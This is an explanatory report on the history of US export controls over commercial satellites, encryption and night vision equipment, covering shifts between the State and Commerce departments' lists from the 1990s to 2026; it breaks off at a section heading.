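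*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999* moved every satellite on the commercial list to the munitions list, effective March 15, 1999. It also moved "related items", such as satellite fuel, test equipment, replacement parts and the hardware that joins a satellite to a rocket. The law exempted licenses Commerce had already issued and applications companies had already filed.

The law added controls that went further than simply restoring State's authority:

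- Defense had to approve a plan for protecting technology before any license could go ahead, and the National Security Agency had to approve a separate plan for encryption.
- Defense had to monitor every aspect of a foreign launch at the company's expense, including technical discussions.
- After a failed foreign launch, American companies needed State licenses to take part in the investigation, and Defense had to monitor their work.
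- Before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, the President had to certify to Congress that it would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities.

The licensing and monitoring rules responded directly to the crash investigations and did not apply to launches in NATO countries or other major allies, or by their nationals. But the law also put satellites on the munitions list regardless of their capabilities or destination, so a communications satellite for a British customer became a defense article because of events in China.

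It also took away the President's power to move satellites off the list. Satellites became the only dual-use items that a statute required the government to control as defense articles. State could no longer remove a type of satellite when foreign firms began to sell it or when its military value declined.

State interpreted its mandate broadly, according to an analysis that Lamb quotes. It treated satellite components as munitions too, and asked foreign operators for new agreements even if their American satellites had been in orbit for years. But in late 2000, Commerce was still licensing 16 kinds of "space qualified" items while the White House considered which department should control them.

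### What did State control cost the industry?

The best-known study, by BIS and the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2007, found that the American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. It also estimated that the ITAR cost companies an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. Hoffner puts the four-year loss at about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales, but only about 1 percent of its overall revenue.

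The fall in market share is weaker evidence against State control than it looks. In its revenue figures, the Satellite Industry Association counts a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after it was ordered. Many of the satellites in the 1996–1998 figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when State still controlled most of them. Hoffner also found that the American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The share might have been higher under Commerce, but State control alone cannot explain both the fall and the recovery.

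Hoffner's comparison has weaknesses too. Hoffner treats satellites as under State's control for all but a few years before 1999, which leaves out the partial transfer of 1992. The rules after 1999 were also stricter than the earlier ones, because Congress had added monitoring and planning requirements. So the effects of State control in 1994 are a poor guide to its effects in 2003.

Other causes could account for much of the decline. The telecommunications market collapsed around the time companies were ordering the satellites launched in 2002–2005. The American operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic canceled a large planned constellation. The slump may have reduced the American share by hurting American manufacturers more than their competitors, because so many of the failed projects were American. Iridium had also launched 88 satellites from 1997 to 1999, which probably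 made the starting share unusually high. Lamb adds that exchange rates were unfavorable to American exporters and that European governments were already supporting their own space industries. Neither Lamb nor Hoffner calculates how much each cause contributed.

European manufacturers tried to profit from the American rules. In 2002, Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, one that supposedly contained no parts under State's control. Its main appeal was that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket without American approval. But the first one did not launch until April 2005, so their sales explain little of the drop in revenue share before then. Thales Alenia Space, which took over the business, had dropped the line by 2013. State also discovered that the company's most profitable ITAR-free model had contained controlled American parts all along, because several suppliers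 had not obtained the necessary licenses.

Market share is also a poor measure for many of the companies affected, because it counts finished satellites, while the see-through rule mainly hurts firms that sell parts to foreign manufacturers. An American satellite company could win more orders while an American parts supplier lost its customers in Europe.

The "Deep Dive" survey is more useful here because it covered the whole supply chain. BIS ran it from June 2012 to April 2013 for the Air Force, NASA and the agency that operates American spy satellites. BIS had legal authority to require answers, and it received 3,780 responses from companies, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. Of the respondents, 995, including 519 small businesses, had used the export control system for space products or services between 2009 and 2012.

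About 35 percent of those 995 exporters reported losing sales because of export controls. BIS asked them to choose a dollar range for their losses, then added up the low ends and the high ends to estimate a total of $988 million to $2 billion over four years. The losses were concentrated, with 226 respondents reporting less than $2 million each and two reporting more than $100 million each.

| Reported effect | Respondents |
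|---|---|
| Avoided exporting items under the ITAR | 336 |
| Avoided exporting items under the EAR | 201 |
| Contributed to the creation of foreign competitors or business lines | 128 |
| Changed research and development spending | 100 |
| Abandoned or altered space business lines | 83 |
| Moved production or research abroad | 19 |

One company said it was "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Another refused to sell magnets to a Canadian firm, although nobody had denied a license. It refused because it couldn't work out whether the rules covered the magnets, even though the customer said they didn't.

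These numbers are estimates from companies that stood to gain from looser rules. Respondents had to guess which sales they would otherwise have won, and the survey gave them a list of adverse effects but no list of benefits. The dollar total covers both sets of regulations, and 27 of the firms that said they avoided the EAR mentioned the ITAR in their explanations. The survey is good evidence that the rules drove away some foreign customers, especially from parts suppliers, but it does not show that the rules caused the fall from 63 to 41 percent.

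The export rules may also have harmed national security, which they were meant to protect, by weakening domestic suppliers. Lamb found that American military satellite programs had come to depend on foreign suppliers for some components and services, for the first time in the Pentagon's history.

### The 2012 risk assessment

Congress asked for a formal assessment in section 1248 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2010. The resulting *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, concluded that communications satellites without classified components, lower-performance Earth-observation satellites, and most parts for both types no longer belonged on the munitions list. State, which in 1995 had refused to give up satellites with sensitive characteristics, joined Defense in asking Congress to let the President decide.

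The departments gave several reasons. Many satellite technologies had become less critical to national security over the previous 15 years, and foreign companies offered equivalents of some of them. The United States was also the only spacefaring nation that controlled all commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers often avoided American parts because they couldn't be sure of getting permission to reexport them. This also made the controls less useful for intelligence, since the government learns less about foreign satellites that contain no American parts.

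License records suggested that much of the licensing work was unnecessary. In 2011, the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and another 4 percent with conditions. Only 0.3 percent were denied or returned for lack of information.

The departments warned in their assessment that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites for basic military communications, surveillance or jamming. Without suitable Commerce controls, they wrote, a transfer could significantly improve another country's military potential. They therefore worked with Commerce to design replacement controls, including a presumption that the government would deny exports to China and other embargoed countries. A European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would need an American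 license to go to China.

The departments regarded expertise as more dangerous than hardware. An American engineer's explanation of a launch failure could help a country more than taking apart a satellite, so they wanted State to keep control of services that support foreign launches, including failure analysis. They also wanted more flexible monitoring. The 1998 law required the government to monitor a launch in Russia so closely that companies had to guard a special table for holding the satellite, even after the satellite was no longer on it. Yet the law did not require monitors when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

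The assessment has limits as evidence. Its finding that the risks were acceptable depends on the replacement controls working as planned. It describes foreign availability in general terms and does not compare particular American and foreign products. The approval figures cover friendly countries, so they are weak evidence of the risk elsewhere, and they omit sales that companies never attempted. The strongest evidence may be that Defense and State reached the conclusion, because they had been the main opponents of the 1996 transfer.

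### The 2013 law and the 2014 rules

President Obama signed the law that restored presidential authority on January 2, 2013. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, State and Commerce proposed new rules in May 2013 and issued them on May 13, 2014. Most of the changes took effect on November 10, 2014, as part of Export Control Reform.

The Defense Department decided what should stay on the munitions list by asking whether each item was inherently military. An item that was also common in civilian space work stayed only if it gave a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from the United States. The test therefore included foreign availability, which goes further than the State Department's current general policy.

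Commercial communications satellites and lower-performance observation satellites moved to Commerce, along with planetary rovers, space probes and hundreds of thousands of individual parts. They went into a new set of entries called the 500 series, with spacecraft in 9A515. The license exception for close allies also covers many of these items. Of the 20 countries where the "Deep Dive" respondents had the most foreign space customers, 13 qualified for it.

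Shortly before the rules came out, BIS listed what would remain on the munitions list:

- satellites for intelligence collection, missile tracking, nuclear detection, navigation or attacking other spacecraft
- observation satellites with certain military applications
- spacecraft with classified equipment or functions
- habitats for people in space
- sixteen technologies critical to military functions, such as certain antennas and optics
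- payloads that the Defense Department had funded

The 2013 law kept a firm bar on China by requiring a policy of denial for 500-series exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. This was the biggest difference from 1996, when moving satellites off the munitions list also freed them from some of the arms embargo's restrictions. As with the 600 series, the 25 percent allowance for American content does not apply to foreign products going to China.

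Hoffner argues that this bar made reform politically possible. In 2010, an executive at the space company Bigelow Aerospace had predicted that reformers would "have to completely take China off the table". Hoffner adds that both periods of loosening came when government space spending was falling and commercial launches were booming, which may have made officials keener to help manufacturers find customers. But that pattern rests on only two cases, whereas officials who negotiated the reform confirmed that Congress insisted on the China restrictions.

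The bar also kept American firms out of China, which had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, so the reform mainly made it easier to sell to allies. The reform has lasted longer than the 1996 transfer, probably because Congress, Defense and State had all agreed to it and because it gave critics of trade with China much less to attack.

### Revisions since 2014

Later changes have been smaller. In January 2017, the State Department revised the spacecraft category again after reading public comments, and the Office of Space Commerce reported that the new text included several changes industry had requested. State clarified its controls on satellite thrusters in 2018. In 2019, after President Trump ordered a review of space regulations, State and Commerce asked companies what else should change.

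The next major package, in October 2024, consisted of four rules. The law firm Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* treats it as the first large revision since the 2014 reform. One final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), removed license requirements for certain spacecraft and related items going to Australia, Canada and Britain. A second Commerce rule, which took effect while the bureau was still accepting comments, eased controls on less sensitive items for a wider group of friendly countries. According to *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls*, it exempted many parts in the catch-all entry from some license requirements.

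The other two rules were only proposals. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024) proposed to revise the munitions-list categories for launch vehicles and spacecraft, and to create license exemptions for civil space activities. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* reported that the government had still not finished this work two years later. CSIS objected that the proposal would restrict American radar, radio-frequency and infrared technology in ways that foreign competitors would not face. It also reported that some foreign firms were again advertising their products as "ITAR-free".

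Two more changes were under way in 2026. In June, BIS sent another rule on space exports to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). On August 20, the White House issued *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026). It gives State and Commerce 120 days to review their export controls so that companies can sell more launch technology to allies and partners, according to *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy*, a summary by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig. The deadline is December 18, 2026, and the space news site SpaceQ reports that the departments must then repeat the review every two years.

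## Why did encryption leave the munitions list?

Commercial encryption left the munitions list on December 30, 1996, within weeks of the last commercial communications satellites. Congress sent the satellites back to State in 1999, but encryption has stayed with Commerce. The move made little difference at first. Companies still needed a license to sell strong encryption to most foreign customers, and the government used the new rules to press companies to build products that investigators could unlock. Commerce did not drop most of the license requirements until January 2000.

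### What the National Security Agency wanted

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces encryption's place on the munitions list to the years after World War II, when nearly all the buyers were armed forces and governments. The State Department treated all encryption as a munition, whatever its strength or purpose. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which secures internet commerce, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules.

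The State Department took advice on encryption mainly from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Congress asked the National Research Council for an outside study of the policy. After talking to senior officials, the council concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials accepted they could not stop forever. The other was to watch and influence the industry. A company that wanted to export had to show the government how its product worked, and the government's terms affected what the company sold.

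Even weak encryption can hamper an intelligence agency if enough people use it. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. An encrypted message stands out when few people use encryption, and the agency can store it and work on it later. If many people encrypt their messages, the interesting ones no longer stand out, and recording all the encrypted traffic would fill the agency's disks.

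The NSA had also tried to restrain research. According to the National Research Council, an NSA employee warned an engineers' association in the 1970s that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography could violate export law. The researchers gave the talk anyway. The agency then hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publishing, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion.

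Export controls worked better, and they also affected products sold at home. No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of building a strong version for Americans and a weaker one for export. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version at home too. Diffie and Landau argue that by the 1990s the government valued this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one. The council confirmed the domestic effect but did not go as far as Diffie and Landau in its account of the government's motive.

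The munitions rules worked poorly for commercial software. A license could take weeks or months, and the applicant had to name the final customer, whom a company selling through resellers often did not know. Military and civilian encryption were also hard to tell apart by strength, because a cipher strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

### Key length and the cracking of DES

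A digital key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. The last column of this table uses the speed of a machine built in 1998 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 88 billion a second |
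|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | About 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | About 340 trillion trillion trillion | More than 100 billion billion years |

The 56-bit row matters most because 56 bits was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the NSA modified. The government adopted it in 1977 to protect its unclassified data, and banks and software companies used it widely.

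The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted to disprove official claims that cracking one DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers. In less than a year, and for less than $250,000, it built a machine that connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours and won a public contest. The previous record, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days. The result was somewhat lucky, because the key turned up after only about a quarter of the possible keys had been tried. An average search would have taken almost five days. In January 1999 the foundation and a worldwide team of volunteers cut the time to just under 23 hours (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

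So a small nonprofit could read a DES message, and presumably so could any government, large company or well-funded criminal group. But at almost five days per key, one machine would break fewer than 80 keys a year. It threatened valuable secrets much more than it helped anyone monitor ordinary traffic. The foundation published its designs only on paper, because putting them on the internet might have broken the export rules.

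### Weak encryption goes first

The Commerce Department had taken over control of some encryption exports well before 1996. Until 1983, every encryption export needed its own State Department license. By 1990, the State Department had given up control of products that only check a user's identity or detect tampering. It also exempted products built solely for banking transactions, however strong their encryption, because security officials thought the world's financial system was worth protecting.

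In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on terms for mass-market programs. A program could move to Commerce if it used one of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. To prove that a program qualified, the company encrypted test data with a key that State supplied and sent back the result. The source code, which programmers can easily change, usually remained a munition even when the finished program moved.

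The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 computer. The limit did not fully satisfy the NSA either, because millions of people using even 40-bit encryption would have made it much harder for the agency to sort through messages.

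Stronger encryption was already spreading despite the export rules. In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case.

### Clipper and key escrow

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, whose 80-bit keys made it far stronger than DES. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each key in two parts, which they could combine to read a user's messages. *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, from the Washington think tank New America, treats Clipper as the true start of a long public fight over encryption.

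Few people bought the chip, and accounts differ on why the plan failed. Blaze, a cryptographer who published the first of several flaws in the system in 1994, maintains that technical weaknesses rather than privacy objections caused the chip's failure. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, consider the industry's economic case the decisive reason that key escrow ended. These explanations partly concern different failures. A design flaw can explain why the government gave up on one chip, but not why companies and foreign customers also rejected the other forms of escrow it proposed over the next several years.

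In one of those proposals, made in August 1995, the administration offered to move encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits to Commerce Department control if the keys were "properly escrowed". By 1996 officials preferred the term "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad reputation.

### The 1996 report

A National Research Council committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that its spread was inevitable. Opponents of export controls had expected the Council to support the administration. The committee's 16 members included many former officials, and 13 members had received security clearances. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. Products with 56-bit DES would qualify automatically for Commerce's list, and the government would raise that threshold as computers improved. Companies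 would have to give the government their technical specifications in confidence.

The committee had to settle a dispute about foreign availability. Critics of the controls cited a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Defenders cited a study in which Commerce and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Both findings could be true, because a customer abroad could buy a separate encryption program but would struggle to find a foreign office suite that encrypted its files. The committee therefore believed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption but would eventually push security-conscious customers toward foreign suppliers.

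The committee thought some encryption should stay on the munitions list. It called encryption inherently dual-use, but also a critical military technology with few substitutes. The President moved more products to the Commerce Department's control than the committee had recommended, but gave their makers less freedom to export them.

### Executive Order 13026 and the December rules

Vice President Al Gore announced the plan on October 1, 1996. On November 15, President Clinton ordered all encryption products moved from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, except those designed or adapted for military use. In a memorandum printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), Clinton cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. He added that the department could control these products without compromising foreign policy.

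The accompanying executive order, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), attached conditions that made Commerce's controls much more like State's:

- Commerce did not have to loosen a control because a foreign company sold an equivalent product. Clinton reasoned that arguing the point in public or in court could reveal classified information.
- The Justice Department gained a vote on the committees that settled disagreements over license applications.
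- Commerce had to control encryption software for what it could do, regardless of any information it might convey. This wording probably answered Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger, who were each challenging the controls on code in court.
- Americans needed permission to help foreigners develop encryption, much as they did for defense services under the ITAR.
- The rules could promote key recovery.

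State and Commerce both published their rules on December 30. State said the transfer did "not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Commerce's rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, 1996), required a license for exports to every country except Canada and denied encryption the usual de minimis allowance for American content in foreign products. Publicly available source code needed a license if it was on a disk or the internet, but not if it was printed in a book. State's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work, which strengthened the impression that little had changed.

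The main new freedom was that, for two years, a company could export 56-bit products without individual licenses if it submitted a satisfactory plan to develop or sell key-recovery products. Commerce checked the company's progress every six months and could refuse to renew the permission. Key-recovery products could be of any strength, as long as officials with legal authority could read the messages "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

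The transfer was therefore partly a way to encourage companies to build key recovery into their products. *Encryption Technology*, by the Congressional Research Service, describes how the administration used easier exports as the incentive, knowing that most companies would sell the same product at home. The change of list itself also gave companies some benefit. In *Encryption* (1999), part of a report on its foreign policy controls, the Commerce Department suggested that some civilian customers had disliked buying something that the United States called a munition.

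According to that report, Commerce received 1,753 applications for encryption exports in fiscal 1998. It approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned the other 165 without a decision. These figures leave out any company that had weakened its product to avoid needing a license or had never looked for foreign customers, so they can make the controls look more lenient than they were.

### The relaxations of 1998

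Commerce first made exceptions for particular kinds of customers. In May 1997 it allowed banks to give customers home-banking software with keys of any length. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration let companies sell general encryption products of any strength to banks and other financial institutions in specified countries.

A broader rule followed on the last day of 1998, as the two-year window for 56-bit products closed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans and allowed 56-bit exports after one technical review. It also created License Exception ENC, which let companies export certain encryption products without individual licenses. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive encryption of any strength. Insurers, health organizations and online merchants in listed countries could too,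 though merchants could use it only for buying and selling, not for general messaging. The exception excluded military hospitals and foreign drug manufacturers.

Gore had announced these changes in September, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation cracked DES. So the public already knew 56-bit encryption was weak when the government gave up its conditions on it. Customers increasingly wanted 128 bits, which cost no more to provide, and Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late".

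The administration also tried to get other countries to control stronger products. In late 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption up to 64 bits. This implied that they would control anything stronger, but each country still made its own licensing decisions. Reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, then made many Europeans suspect that the United States was spying on their companies, and European governments became more interested in strong encryption for their own citizens.

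### The rules of 2000

On September 16, 1999, the White House (1999) announced that key length would no longer determine most export decisions. Attorney General Janet Reno and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre took part in the briefing. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999), the journalist Declan McCullagh noted that the reversal was sudden, since Reno had been warning Congress about encryption as recently as July.

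The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other nongovernment customers nearly anywhere. They could ship 30 days after filing a complete request if Commerce had not objected. "Retail" products, meaning those sold widely with little customization or support, could also go to foreign governments, but other products for governments still needed a license. Programmers could post open-source code after sending Commerce the web address or a copy.

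The table compares the rules for several exports. It leaves out Canada, which had easier terms, and the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism, where the bans continued.

| Export | Before the 1996 transfer | 1997–1998 | 1999 | From January 14, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bit product to a foreign manufacturer | State license | Commerce license, unless the seller had an approved key-recovery plan | No license after a review | No license after a review |
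| 128-bit product without key recovery to a foreign manufacturer | State license | Commerce license | Commerce license | No license after a review |
| The same product to a foreign ministry | State license | Commerce license | Commerce license | No license after a review if retail; otherwise a license |
| Strong open-source encryption code on the internet | State license | Commerce license | Commerce license | Notice to Commerce |

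Only the first row shows much change when encryption moved to Commerce. For a company selling 128-bit products, the important date was in 2000.

In June 2000 the European Union went further, announcing that it would end controls on encryption trade among its members and several close partners. The United States responded in July, and in October the Bureau of Export Administration removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government customers for exports to the Union and eight other countries.

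### Why the government gave way

The clearest immediate pressure came from Congress. Members had introduced bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but never had close to enough votes to override Clinton's promised veto. In 1999 one of these bills, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was headed for a floor vote when the administration announced similar changes. By acting first, the administration avoided a statute that would have limited its power to tighten the rules again. Diffie and Landau also mention an electoral motive, since Gore was running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

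Members of Congress were responding largely to the software and electronic commerce industries. In May 1999 the president of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (1999) testified that strict controls hurt both American companies and national security. Companies argued that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, whose products had grown in number. A December 1997 survey found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 from the United States.

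Officials disputed what such counts proved. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that they had first denied that foreign products existed and then dismissed them as inferior. Commerce did call foreign products inferior in its 1999 report, but in the same passage it conceded that few customers tested a product's encryption before buying. Customers chose by price, features and advertised strength, and some foreign sellers mentioned the American controls in their marketing. If so, better engineering was little help to an American company that could advertise only 56 bits. Still, Commerce had a point that American software dominated the world market, so the industry's losses were probably more potential than actual.

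Key recovery had also failed to become the standard that officials hoped for, so they had less to gain from restricting other products. The internet had made it hard to stop software at a border. Diffie and Landau particularly emphasize open-source software, which programmers in many countries write together. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves. The government itself wanted commercial software to be more secure, because the armed forces hoped to save money by buying it, but export rules discouraged companies from securing it. The lawsuits also gave officials a reason to change the rules before the Supreme Court could strike them down.

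The role of the intelligence agencies is harder to establish. Diffie and Landau argue that the NSA lost interest as the debate turned to crime, because key recovery with court orders suited the police better than an agency that sifted foreign communications in bulk. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives a different account, in which the White House knowingly accepted some loss of access for the agencies in exchange for secure communications and a strong industry. In that account, the loss was small because few people bothered to encrypt. According to The Daily Dot, former NSA director Michael Hayden told a panel that the agency got around encryption by collecting bulk data and metadata (records of who contacted whom). He was speaking in hindsight, so his remark doesn't show that officials were counting on those methods in 1999.

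Jarvis and Martin's emphasis on economics overlaps with Diffie and Landau's emphasis on the internet, since the internet created much of the commercial demand. Together they explain why the pressure kept growing, while the House bill best explains why the government gave way in September 1999. Foreign competition mattered mainly through its influence on Congress and the industry, because Clinton's 1996 order meant officials did not have to consider it.

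The new policy remained in place after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Weeks after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported the idea, and he soon dropped it.

### What the government still controls

Military encryption is still on the munitions list. The 1996 rule kept several kinds of equipment and software there if they had been designed or adapted for military use, including systems for keeping information secret, breaking codes and generating the signal patterns that make military radio hard to intercept or jam. The current entry also covers equipment for intelligence agencies.

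Commercial encryption remains on Commerce's list, mostly under 5A002 for hardware and 5D002 for software. The Bureau of Industry and Security abolished the key-recovery exception as obsolete, but companies still rely on License Exception ENC. For many products, a company can classify the item itself, ship it and report to Commerce once a year. The rules are even looser for mass-market products, such as ordinary phones and web browsers.

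Exporters of more sensitive products, including some network infrastructure equipment and source code that is not public, must submit a classification request and wait 30 days. They generally also need a license to sell these products to government customers outside a list of friendly countries. Since 2021, programmers who publish encryption source code have had to notify Commerce only if it uses nonstandard methods.

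## Why is night vision still split between the two lists?

The State Department gave up part of its control over night vision equipment in 1994 but has kept much of the rest. Two devices with the same detector can fall under different departments, depending on what each device does and whom its maker designed it for. Officials have repeatedly tried to separate military from civilian equipment by performance alone, with limited success, because civilian products keep reaching the same performance.

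### Image intensifiers and thermal sensors

Most night vision equipment uses one of two technologies. One is the image intensifier tube, which amplifies faint light. The light strikes a surface called a photocathode, which releases electrons. A plate with microscopic channels multiplies the electrons, and a phosphor screen turns them into a visible picture. Manufacturers sort tubes into generations, and later generations generally give brighter, sharper images.

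Thermal sensors need no light, because they detect the infrared radiation that people, engines and other warm objects give off. The detector is a focal plane array, a grid of tiny elements that each produce one pixel. Cooled arrays are more sensitive but need refrigeration. Uncooled arrays work at about room temperature, so cameras that use them are smaller and cheaper.

A thermal array only supplies a picture of warm and cool areas, so the same array can help a soldier aim a rifle, a driver notice a pedestrian or a fire crew search a smoky room. For the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), 45 manufacturers and sellers described their products and reported both military and civilian customers for firearm sights, vehicle vision systems and border surveillance equipment. Military versions differed mainly in their tougher packaging, weapon mounts, more stable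 software and higher frame rates.

### Where the line runs

State controls night vision under Category XII of the munitions list. Commerce mainly uses three entries: 6A002 for detectors, 6A003 for cameras and 6A993 for less capable cameras. The table gives some of the main conditions in the eCFR text of July 2026.

| Equipment | What puts it on the munitions list |
|---|---|
| Goggles, binoculars and monoculars with a tube | An autogated third-generation tube (one that switches rapidly on and off to cope with bright light), any later generation, or a display that combines the tube's picture with a thermal one |
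| Thermal goggles and binoculars | Design for a military end user |
| Weapon sights and clip-on imagers | Design to mount on a weapon or withstand recoil, plus a thermal array, a third-generation tube or a second-generation tube with a sensitivity above 350 microamps per lumen |
| Mobile thermal surveillance systems | Ability to recognize a tank in real time more than 3 kilometers away |
| Separate tubes, arrays and camera cores | "Specially designed" for a defense article |

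Commerce's rules depend heavily on frame rate, measured in frames per second (Hz). According to a Department of Energy guide, uncooled thermal video cameras that run faster than 9 Hz fall under 6A003. Slower ones fall under 6A993 and can go to most countries without a license. Nine frames a second is enough for an inspector to find a leaking window, but too slow to show a moving target smoothly.

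The controls also depend on resolution. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the license requirement for certain thermal cameras going to 36 destinations, because such cameras were becoming available around the world. To qualify, a camera could have at most 111,000 pixels, just enough for a 384-by-288 array, and a frame rate of at most 60 Hz. The exemption did not cover sales to military users or cameras that the buyer would build into another product.

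### One camera under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company makes an uncooled thermal camera with a 320-by-240 array, or 76,800 pixels, for finding heat leaks in buildings. It sells three versions to civilian customers.

| Version | Entry | Customer in Germany | Customer in Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Hz | 6A993 | No license | No license |
| 30 Hz | 6A003 | No license, but the company must report its sales twice a year | Commerce license |
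| 30 Hz, with a reticle and a housing that mounts on a rifle | Category XII(c)(2) | State license | State license |

The 2009 rule also requires a license for software that raises the frame rate of certain cameras, so the company cannot avoid the frame-rate limit by shipping the slow camera and then emailing an upgrade.

All three versions can contain the same array. If the array is already in production in the building camera, it generally counts as a Commerce part when the company sells it separately, even though the rifle sight that contains it is a munition.

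### Departments claiming the same products

The split began with President George H. W. Bush's order of November 1990, which also led to the first transfer of satellites. In 1992, State, Defense and Commerce signed a classified agreement on how Commerce would license night vision equipment. In 1994, State transferred nonmilitary tubes and arrays to Commerce, along with commercial systems, even those containing military tubes or arrays.

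The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2001) found that the agreement broke down in 1998, partly because the technology was changing so quickly. Defense and State considered an item a munition if Defense had paid for any of its development or if it was first designed for the military, however long ago. Commerce looked at how customers currently used the item, citing the ITAR's wording at the time about "predominant civil applications".

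The departments could not agree on what counted as a commercial system. Defense argued that a camera needed a lens to qualify, and Commerce disagreed. This mattered because most of Commerce's night vision applications were for cameras.

Disagreements sent 259 night vision applications to an interagency committee. Most were eventually approved, but officials reviewed each one from the beginning, even if they had already approved the same product for the same buyer. For example, a company in a NATO country had received American equipment under two licenses, first to develop a product and then to start making it. When the company needed more equipment to keep its production line open, its supplier's next application stalled.

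The dispute affected at least 33 products. In June 2000, State's nonproliferation bureau asked the department's licensing office to rule on them, but the office wanted the manufacturers to apply instead. One exporter sent matching applications to State and Commerce to see which would license its product first.

In September 2002, GAO reported that Commerce had improperly classified some items that were under State's jurisdiction. From fiscal 1998 to 2001, Commerce had consulted State and Defense on only 40 of 12,457 classification requests. Two companies had obtained Commerce classifications for products containing night vision technology, but Defense objected when they applied for export licenses. Commerce denied misclassifying anything, and the night vision cases do not settle the matter, since State was still reviewing one of the products and Commerce had told the other company to ask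 State for a ruling. But Defense noticed these cases only because the companies needed licenses, so it would not have had the same chance to notice a mistake about a product that could ship without one.

State's formal rulings were not a reliable remedy either. Across all products, Commerce and Defense disagreed in 35 percent of the cases where both gave State a recommendation, and State missed the 95-day limit in 62 percent of its rulings. State put one night vision request on hold until a wider review of the munitions list could settle the question.

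The problem continued after that review. In January 2007, GAO designated the government's programs for protecting critical technologies "high-risk", partly because of disputes between State and Commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). That July, GAO testified that the two departments had still not settled who controlled certain sensitive items, which in effect left exporters to choose their own rules.

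### The ITT case

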